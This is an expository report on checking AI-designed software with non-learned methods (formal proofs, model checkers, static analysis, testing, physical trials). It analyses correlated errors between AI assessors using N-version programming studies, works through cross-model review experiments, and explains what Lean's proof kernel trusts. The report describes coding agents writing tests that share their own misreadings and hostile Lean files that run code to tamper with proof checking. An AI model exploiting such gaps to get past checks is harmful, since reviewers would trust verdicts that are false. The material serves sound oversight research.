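# Non-learned assessment methods as a check on AI-designed systems

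## AI assessors, non-learned methods and shared error

Language models now write large amounts of software and also review much of it. The review misses a fault when the reviewing system makes the same mistake as the designing system. One proposed remedy is to add checks whose results do not come from a trained model: machine-checked mathematical proof, static code analysis, testing and physical trials. Most proposals combine these with human review.

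Suppose a company asks a language model to build the feed of a social network. One rule is that users "can see ads posted by everyone", meaning that an ad may reach people who do not follow the advertiser. The model interprets "can" as "must" and writes a specification (the statement of what the system must do) that puts every ad in every user's feed. It then writes a program to do this, along with tests that fail if any ad is missing from any feed. The program meets the specification and passes every test, but an ad that a user hides is back in their feed the next morning.

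The story is invented, but a language model has made the same misreading in practice. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked a model for test cases on this requirement, and several of them treated a user who did not see an ad as a violation. Omissions can spread in the same way. The blog post *Spec, Code, Tests, One Author* describes a hypothetical billing system whose specification, code and tests all leave out the customer who changes currency between a purchase and a refund, so no test fails.

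*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a production fault of this type in a personal-assistant system that Wu built with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. A function looked for a file in three places, none of which contained the deployed file. The tests passed throughout because their sample data was based on the same wrong assumption about the file's location. The system ran in an unfiltered fallback mode for five days without anyone noticing. Because a person and a model shared the work, the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that one model made the mistake twice.

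### Terms

An AI assessor is a learned model, usually a language model, used to judge whether a design or program is acceptable. A non-learned method assesses it using fixed rules, logic or physical measurement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes "deterministic" verifiers, such as compilers and test suites, from a language model acting as judge. Persuasive wording cannot change a test result, whereas a model may score the same output differently on two occasions and tends to be lenient with its own work. "Non-learned" is the broader term because it includes physical trials, which have measurement noise and so are not strictly deterministic.

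A shared error, such as the misreading of "can", is a single mistake that affects both a design and its assessment, or several assessments at once. The result for the whole system is common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail together from one cause. The idea is much older than language models. The vocabulary of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, has an entry for "common cause" failures, in which a single cause makes items fail that engineers would otherwise consider independent. According to a note to the entry, the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) has a slightly narrower meaning, in which the items must also fail in the same manner, but the difference matters little for what follows.

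Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how this happens when a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and repairs code by itself) tests its own work. Let *S* be the written specification and *Ŝ* the agent's interpretation of it. The agent derives both the program and the tests from *Ŝ*, and repairs the program until the tests pass. If *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program and tests can agree with each other but not with *S*. This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat or cut corners. In the story of the feed, the misreading came earlier, between the company's request and *S*, so even a perfect reading of *S* would not have exposed it.

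### The methods

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the user writes a statement and a proof, and the program checks the proof (van Doorn 2024, *The internals of Lean*). For software, the statement is usually that a program meets its formal specification, which is written in a logical language so that a machine can check the program against it. Such a proof holds for every input, including strange ones that no tester would have thought of (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). The check covers only the exact statement the user wrote. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

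A model checker takes a model of a system, which is a simplified description of its possible states and the steps between them, and a property that should always hold, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. It explores the states, either fully or up to some bound, and returns a sequence of steps that leads to a violation or reports that it found none. The result covers only the part of the model that was explored, and it applies to the real system only where the model matches that system.

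Static analyzers examine a program's text without running it. They apply rules for particular kinds of fault, such as reading past the end of an array, and issue warnings. A program that gets no warnings may still contain faults that the analyzer has no rules for or whose rules are switched off, and many analyzers also miss some instances of the faults they do check for.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. Code called the harness feeds in the inputs and records success or failure, based on an oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is right. Fuzzers are testing tools that generate inputs in bulk, and their oracle often checks only whether the program crashed. A pass shows only that the program met the oracle's standard on the inputs that were run.

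In a physical trial, engineers load, heat, drive or otherwise use a built object, and instruments record what happens. The object's behaviour does not depend on what its designer believed about it. Engineers reach a verdict by comparing the measurements with limits in a test plan. The verdict covers the specimen tested under the conditions of the trial, and any wider conclusion needs an argument that other specimens and conditions are similar.

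This report names human review separately because it follows no fixed rule. People read the requirement, the design or the evidence about the design and decide whether to accept. They can also judge whether the specification requires the right thing, which the other methods cannot do. Their verdict covers only what they examined, and its independence is easily lost. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

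### Mechanical verdicts and authored inputs

Each non-learned method has a mechanical rule that turns inputs into a verdict and works the same way for everyone. It also has a part that somebody has to write, which determines what the verdict is about.

| Method | Mechanical part | Authored part |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Checking that each step of a proof follows | Formal specification and the definitions it uses |
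| Model checker | Exploring states and looking for violations | Model of the system, property, bound |
| Static analyzer | Applying fault rules to program text | Rules, configuration, list of warnings to ignore |
| Tests and fuzzers | Running the program and comparing results | Inputs, oracle, harness |
| Physical trial | Response of the object and its measurement | Test plan, acceptance limits, choice of specimen |

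A formal verifier receives a program and its specification, but not the English description behind them, so it can't detect a specification that fails to match that description. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in it requires the output to contain the same items as the input. In a second example, a contract for removing the first element of an array has one wrong index, so it describes removing the last element instead. That contract also verifies. The verifier works correctly in both cases.

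Sion and April borrow a compact way of writing this down from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson. Let *R* be what the people involved want, *W* the assumptions about the environment in which the system will run, and *P* the program. Correct development then needs two things:

- *P* ⊨ *S*: the program satisfies the specification.
- *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*: the specification, together with the assumptions about the environment, guarantees what people want.

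The symbol ⊨ stands for "guarantees". Tools can check the first condition by proof or by sampling. The second contains *R*, which exists in ordinary language and people's expectations, and *W*, which can prove wrong about the real environment at any time. Chen and Cheng (2026) reach the same division from a theory of architecture in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In their scheme, machines check the program against the specification, the tests against the specification and the program against the tests, while people judge whether the specification fits the world.

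People used to write the specifications and tests for non-learned methods almost by default, but now AI often does. Sion and April describe a typical workflow in which the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs and interprets the failures. Amster and colleagues observe that language models increasingly write specifications as well as code. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model has to write a specification and then a program that verifies against it. There is a strong practical reason to hand over this work. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, proving an AI-generated system correct first requires a complete and flawless formal specification, and few organisations have people with the time or training to write one. This raises the question of how much protection a non-learned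 method still gives once AI writes its inputs.

### The argument and the doubt

The argument for these methods is that their errors have different causes from those of AI assessors. A language model overlooks a fault because of its training, and another model with similar training may well overlook it too, though how often different models err together has to be measured. An analyzer or a proof checker can also fail, but because of a bug in its code or a gap in its rules. Ghanem's example is a memory-safety sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program for illegal memory access. It has no learned expectations about how such code usually looks, so it checks code that resembles a thousand correct programs as strictly as any other. Ghanem therefore prefers such tools to AI assessors wherever they exist for the property being assessed, but writes that "Coverage, not independence, is their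 weakness." For example, an analyzer will not detect a flawed business rule, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss a data leak that doesn't cause one.

Non-learned tools are independent of an AI model's errors when taken alone, but their inputs can carry those errors in. If the model that misread a requirement also writes the test oracle, the test runner will apply that oracle with complete reliability and fail to catch the misreading.

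Despite this doubt, the tools can still be useful in such a setting. Suppose the model in the opening story had understood the rule about ads but made a simple mistake in the program that left out the last ad in the list. Its own specification and tests could have caught the mistake, since only the program contained it. A non-learned method with AI-written inputs can find mistakes that are in the design but not in the inputs. It misses mistakes that are in both, and anything the inputs leave out.

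The logic of shared error is clearer than how often models make the same mistake in both a program and its tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models write substantially more tests that confirm a bug when the prompt contains the buggy code than when it contains the repaired version, which is evidence that an error can pass from program to test. Sion and April looked for shared misreadings in their own study and found none. Their coding agent wrote correct programs every time, but its tests left some behavior unexercised. The specifications were precise and the programs small, which the researchers suggest may have suppressed the problem. Their result does not settle the harder case of a model working on a large system from a vague request.

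### The specification as quality gate

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) considers the case where one AI model reviews another's code without a specification. The reviewer can assess whether the code is coherent, but it has no separate statement of what the code was meant to do, so the review "checks code against itself, not against intent". If the two models learned from similar data, they will also tend to overlook the same things. A reviewer from a different company may reduce that overlap, but it still lacks the statement of intent. Zietsman therefore treats diversity and an outside reference as separate needs, and proposes executable specifications for the second. These are short scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this must result", which a tool runs as tests. AI review would still handle questions of structure and architecture that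 nobody has turned into a rule.

Zietsman calls this argument "structural, not empirical" and offers three small experiments as directional support. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers received the functions without a specification, and for comparison a tool ran scenarios aimed at the bugs.

The first set contained textbook bugs, such as a wrong century rule for leap years. Contrary to the hypothesis, Claude found all of them in every run, and Zietsman narrowed the claim to faults that can be recognized only by knowing a specialist field's conventions. The second set contained such faults. At first the code comments included those conventions, so the reviewer had a specification, and Zietsman replaced them with neutral comments. Claude still found most of the bugs, some through clues like a hard-coded 365. It never found the fault in a function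 that interpolated interest rates linearly where bond-market practice is log-linear. In every run, it raised a concern about sorting instead and accepted the interpolation as correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers from three model families. All four missed a medical-coding rule about which codes may serve as the principal diagnosis. Another bug swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule, while Google's Gemini caught the swap each time.

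These results support a weaker claim than the formula, because a reviewer that knows the leap-year rule is comparing the code with outside knowledge even without a specification. The argument is persuasive when the reviewer's training lacked the necessary fact, especially when that fact is a company's unpublished internal policy. Even this claim rests on a few planted bugs and on models from early 2026, and a later model may know a convention that these did not. The scenarios caught every bug, but their author knew where the bugs were, so the perfect score is weak evidence for comparing them with the reviewers.

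The experiments also assumed that the scenarios were correct. Zietsman expects AI to draft specifications with little effort while people remain responsible for checking that the drafts express their intent, and lists defects in the specification itself as a class that no automatic pipeline catches. The argument for an outside reference depends on that human check. If the model that wrote the code also writes the scenarios, and a busy reviewer approves them unread, the scenarios are no longer an outside reference.

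## How correlation limits what a second assessor adds

In Zietsman's experiments, a second model caught one fault that Claude had accepted, but every reviewer missed another fault. How much a second assessor adds depends on which faults it misses as well as how many.

### The joint miss rate

If two assessors, A and B, examine the same program and the developers repair every fault that either reports, a fault survives only if both miss it. A misses a particular fault x with probability θA(x), and B misses it with probability θB(x). These probabilities vary from fault to fault. For example, a reviewer may nearly always notice a loop that stops one step early but hardly ever notice a wrong unit. A's miss rate pA, the share of real faults that A misses, is the average of θA(x) over all faults, weighted by how common each fault is. B's miss rate pB is the same average of θB(x).

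If A and B work separately, the chance that both miss x is θA(x) times θB(x). Averaging that product over all faults gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = E[θA θB] = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here E is the average over faults. The last step follows from the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the same faults as A, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. Multiplying two 10% miss rates to get a 1% chance that both miss a fault is correct only if the covariance is zero.

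Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) derived this result for two ways of looking for faults in one program, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. It assumes that the assessors work separately. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, that assumption fails and a different formula is needed, which belongs with the methods for combining assessors. The result also leaves out false alarms, although a second assessor adds those as well as detected faults.

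Suppose that 90% of faults are easy and 10% are hard. An AI assessor misses 2% of the easy faults and 80% of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098, or 9.8%. The table shows the result of adding each of three second assessors.

| Second assessor | Misses of easy faults | Misses of hard faults | Miss rate alone | Product of the two miss rates | Missed by both | Covariance |
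|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar AI | 2% | 80% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 6.4% | +0.055 |
| Unrelated tool | 40% | 40% | 40% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Tool for hard faults only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 8.8% | 1.8% | −0.070 |

With the similar AI, both assessors miss 0.02 × 0.02 of the easy faults and 0.80 × 0.80 of the hard ones, or 6.4% of all faults. This is more than six times the figure obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. About four-fifths of the faults that the first AI misses are hard, so the second AI misses 66% of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 9.8% of faults in general.

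The unrelated tool alone is far worse than the AI, but its misses don't depend on difficulty, so it catches 60% of what the AI misses. Beating the pair would take five AI assessors of this kind, because four together would still miss 4.1%.

The tool for hard faults misses 90% of all faults when used alone, and a buyer who saw only that figure would probably reject it. Used with the AI, it misses only the easy faults that the AI also missed, which are 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all faults. A tool that finds half of the easy faults and none of the hard ones has a lower miss rate alone, 55%, but used with the AI it still misses 8.9% of all faults, only slightly fewer than the AI misses alone.

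If anything, the example overstates what the second AI adds. It assumes that each review has a separate 80% chance of missing a hard fault, so the second may catch one that the first missed. If AI assessors of this type always miss the same 80% of hard faults and the same 2% of easy ones, the second review catches nothing new and the joint miss rate stays at 9.8%.

### Why the covariance tends to be positive

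The theory was first developed for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer counts. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why using separate teams is not enough to ensure this. Their argument also applies to assessment if we replace "input" with "fault" and "program fails" with "assessor misses".

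Let θ(x) be the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs by programmers drawn at random from this population both fail on a random input with probability E[θ²], which equals p² + Var(θ), where p is the average failure rate. This is the formula above for two assessors of the same kind, so the covariance becomes a variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. We should therefore expect two programs by separate programmers, or two reviews by the same model, to fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

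They illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, and the excess comes from the condition they share. For two assessors, the shared condition is the fault they are both assessing, and running them in separate sessions and hiding each verdict from the other doesn't remove it.

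The excess is small for the coins, but it can dominate when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of one in 5,000, in which no more than a tenth of the programs failed on any given input. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With some inputs being harder than others, as they had assumed, reaching that rate took seventeen versions.

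In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own function, θA or θB, and what is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The covariance can be zero or negative, and if it is negative, joint failures are rarer than under independence. Littlewood and colleagues conceded that this might seldom happen in practice for programs. They thought it more plausible for fault finding, because testing and code analysis look for faults in different ways.

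They also proved that using two different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If using method A twice would leave as many faults as using method B twice, then using each once leaves fewer, unless each fault is equally hard to find with either method. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which E[θAθB] cannot exceed the square root of E[θA²] · E[θB²]. The result may not hold if the methods differ in quality, because adding a weak second method can be worse than repeating a strong one.

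### Twenty-seven programs by students

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for the same task. The program decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and returns 241 yes-or-no results in all. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and required every program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

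Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, about 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. A shared education at one university doesn't explain the excess, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

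Four students compared the cosines of angles when the task called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student considered only one of these. Knight and Leveson had used a specification that earlier work had already cleaned up, and they believed none of the common faults came from it. They suggested instead that compilers and testing may catch most of the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the misconceptions that many share. If so, a set of programs that has passed a screening could look excellent and still be unusually prone to fail together.

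Separation can also restrict useful communication. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping teams apart would limit communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. The same trade-off applies to AI assessors. A reviewer that never sees the designer's conversation can't inherit misreadings from it, but may also lack the information needed to recognise a wrong requirement.

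### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them, and asked for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran each of these programs on the same million random inputs.

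Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but one program that failed 10,469 times distorts it. Pairing that program with the other 47 accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Within each language, where fewer programs could fail together, the observed number of joint failures was 419 every time and the expected number was between 3 and 24.

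Changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap in failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same agent, the figure was 34 of 52.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group decide by majority vote. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers present this as strong evidence that the technique is useful.

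If the 48 programs failed independently, the expected 115 joint failures would average about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 possible pairs. A group of three contains three pairs, and its vote fails when at least two members fail, so the expected number of failures is about 0.3 per group. The observed mean was more than 400 times that.

Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one bad program, without which the mean for a single program would have been about 173 rather than 387. Voting did little about the largest shared fault. A group either avoided that fault or failed on nearly all the inputs it affected. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419.

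In their abstract, Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Their fault analysis only partly supports this. The largest family of faults comes from using the wrong geometric algorithm for a question that the specification states clearly enough. Two of the launch conditions require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and is larger than necessary when they form an obtuse triangle. A smaller family of faults does involve an ambiguity about how to compare angles near a threshold.

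A clearer specification would help with the angles, but finding the circle fault takes a check that gets its geometry from another source. More random screening tests would be a slow way to find it, since a fault that shows on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 of them. Comparing two of the affected programs would probably have shown no disagreement, because they fail on the same inputs and give only yes-or-no results. The reference program exposed the fault because it used the right circle.

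### More problems and more models

The launch interceptor is a single task, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages and with three styles of prompt, with five samples for each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on a larger test suite.

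On ordinary inputs, about 66% of solution pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, this rose to 72%. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting achieved 43% of the gain possible with independent failures when using three programs, and 44% when using five. When all the programs came from one model, these figures were 27% and 24%. Varying the language helped a little, but varying the prompt made almost no difference.

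Mixing models therefore beat repeating one, but no mixture beat the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached 0.98 alone, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Adding a weaker second model can reduce quality by more than the added variety improves it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the models are equally good.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. In one problem, most of the 34 partly correct programs had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. The 34 programs still showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, which made their errors look diverse. Two assessors can likewise seem independent on one set of faults but share a misconception that a different set would expose.

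The independence baseline in this study treats all tests in a category as equally hard, so part of the measured dependence is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. This matters little for the question of whether voting works. The choice of models is a more serious limit, because the twelve did not include the largest systems, and the stronger ones among them had more distinct failures. Newer models might overlap less, although other evidence suggests the opposite.

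### Cross-model review

The experiments with programs measure joint failure in writing code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) measures it in reviewing, which is closer to assessment. The study used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five deliberately planted errors, 150 in total. Song compared ten review arrangements over 900 sessions. In some, Claude reviewed its own work, and in others one of three models from Google and OpenAI reviewed it.

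The main comparison involved Claude in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both saw only the work itself. One review of each piece by each model gave these counts:

| | Found by GPT-5.4 | Missed by GPT-5.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Missed by Claude | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Together the two models found 85 faults (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

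The table also allows an estimate of the covariance. If the misses were independent, the two models would have had about 54 missed faults in common (94 × 86 ÷ 150). They had 65. The covariance is the joint miss rate, 0.433, minus the product of the two models' miss rates, 0.359, which gives 0.074. Adding a different model therefore helped, but less than its miss rate alone would suggest.

A likely reason for the correlation is that some kinds of fault are harder for both assessors to find. Across all its fresh sessions, Claude found 48% of the factual errors and 19% of the faults where a needed function was missing. GPT-5.4, when it also saw the original request, found 58% and 21%.

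It is less clear that the gain came from using a *different* model. GPT-5.4 found 64 faults in a single review, as many as Claude found in two, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where the two could be compared, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 faults and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant. A lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

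The data have several weaknesses. An automatic matcher decided whether a review had found a seeded fault, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have cost Claude some credit. Claude's results also varied between runs, from 29 faults to 56, and the headline pairing used the best run. Over all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the faults, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. These ranges do not overlap, so mixed pairs probably do have an advantage over repeated Claude reviews, though its size is uncertain.

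Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues on whether stronger models will diverge. It covered more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse among the twelve models they studied. The two studies used different tasks and different measures of agreement, and neither shows what happens when today's leading models review each other.

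### Pairing AI with a different kind of method

The three experiments from 2026 all combine AI assessors with other AI assessors. They show that models from different developers share many failures, but that a second model still catches some faults the first misses, usually more than a second run of the first would. The shared failures are a reason to look beyond a second model, but the experiments do not show how much a non-learned method would add, because none measures the covariance between an AI assessor and a static analyzer, a proof assistant or a physical trial.

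The calculation is simpler for many tools than for a second AI. With fixed settings, a rule-based analyzer either always reports a given fault or never does, so θB(x) is 0 or 1. The joint miss rate is then pB multiplied by the AI's miss rate on the faults that the tool can't find. Developers choosing a tool to go with an AI assessor therefore need to know how often the AI misses those faults. That miss rate may rise if the AI also writes the tool's rules or tests.

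The closest measurement of two different methods comes from Littlewood and colleagues, who used an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran functional tests. Each program contained eight seeded faults that either method could have found.

In the second program, a code reader missed 44.0% of the faults on average and a tester missed 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. The fault-by-fault results give 17.9%, so the covariance was negative, meaning that testers tended to do better on the faults that readers missed more often. For example, 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed another. Two readers together would have missed 25.3% of the faults, and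 two testers 32.9%. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, with a joint miss rate of 19.9% against 19.4% under independence, but a reader and a tester together would still have missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers.

These joint figures are calculated from separate groups, since no reader and tester worked as a pair, and eight faults per program is a very small sample. Part of the reason for the pattern is that readers and testers tended to miss different kinds of fault. Readers missed 70% of the faults involving the labels that encode a train's route over sections of track, while testers missed 29%. On the remaining faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

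Sorting faults into types like this is useful but can underestimate how often two assessors miss the same fault. When Littlewood and colleagues treated all faults of one type as equally hard, they estimated that two readers would both miss 20.7% of the faults in the two programs. The fault-by-fault estimate was 24.4%, because difficulty also varied within each type. A test of an AI assessor alongside an analyzer would therefore have to give both the same seeded faults and record the results for each fault. Their separate miss rates give pA and pB, but calculating the covariance also requires knowing which faults each one missed.

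## Proof assistants and what their checkers take on trust

The errors a proof assistant misses have little to do with what is easy or hard for a language model, so it seems well suited to working alongside an AI assessor. But its checker is a program that runs on top of other programs, and during 2026 AI systems became good at finding mistakes in both the checker and the programs beneath it.

### From a statement to a verdict

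Here is a small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The text after it is the proof. `h` stands for the evidence that p and q both hold. `h.right` extracts the evidence for q, `h.left` extracts the evidence for p, and the brackets combine the two with q first.

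A component called the elaborator first translates this text into a minimal core language, filling in whatever the author left implicit. Longer proofs usually contain tactics, small programs that construct parts of a proof, and the elaborator runs those too. It produces one expression for the statement and another, called the proof term, for the proof. Lean then passes both to the kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects the proof.

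In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is the type of a variable in a program, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. Here `h` has the type p ∧ q, so `h.right` has the type q, `h.left` has the type p, and the pair has the type q ∧ p. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem and later proofs can use it. If `h.left` had come first, the pair would have had the type p ∧ q and the kernel would have rejected it.

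The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so an untrusted AI may write it. A model can submit ten thousand wrong proofs and waste only computing time. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI provers this way to verify cryptographic code. They write in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof.

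People now rely on that principle for proofs too long for anyone to read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

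The kernel also checks definitions, many of which introduce inductive types. An inductive type lists the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The rules for a valid inductive type are intricate, and accepting a bad definition can be enough to allow a proof of False, the proposition that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can certify any statement. A fault that allows this is called a soundness bug, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) still described such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent".

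### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold but that the check does not cover. It includes the kernel and the logic that the kernel implements, since a perfect kernel for a contradictory logic would still accept false theorems. Few people worry about the logic. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Werner that translates a close relative of it into standard set theory with added axioms for very large infinite sets.

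A proof may also use axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and authors can add more. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the proof uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Lean's kernel calculates slowly, so when a proof needs heavy calculation, an author can use a tactic called `native_decide`. Lean then compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this extends the trusted base from the kernel to the entire compiler, where known faults have produced proofs of False.

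*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a proof about finite fields, lists what its readers must trust: Lean's kernel, its compiler and interpreter for 25 large computations, two published results taken as axioms, and the formal statement of the theorem with its four short definitions. External checkers such as lean4lean do not support the mechanism behind the 25 computations, so they could recheck the rest of the proof only if someone first recorded the results of those computations as axioms.

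Users must also trust the software around the kernel that reports its result. In versions of Lean before 4.20, one search tactic could report success although no theorem had passed the kernel. A hostile proof can cause worse failures, because Lean source files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them. Mathematicians write such code, a practice called metaprogramming, to add notation and tactics, but it can also tamper with the process that checks the proof.

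Comparator, which the Lean Language Reference calls the gold standard for this situation, keeps the hostile code from influencing the verdict. A trusted person supplies a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof. The untrusted solution runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can access on the machine, and outputs its finished terms as plain data. Comparator then confirms that these terms prove the same statement, use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct. If the user also enables nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

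### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof had no placeholders for missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers.

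Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the failure a few days later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The bug was in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types, where the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the outer type wasn't used in building its members, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. An ill-formed argument could then allow a proof of False. The developers posted a fix one hour after the report, and the kernel now checks these arguments.

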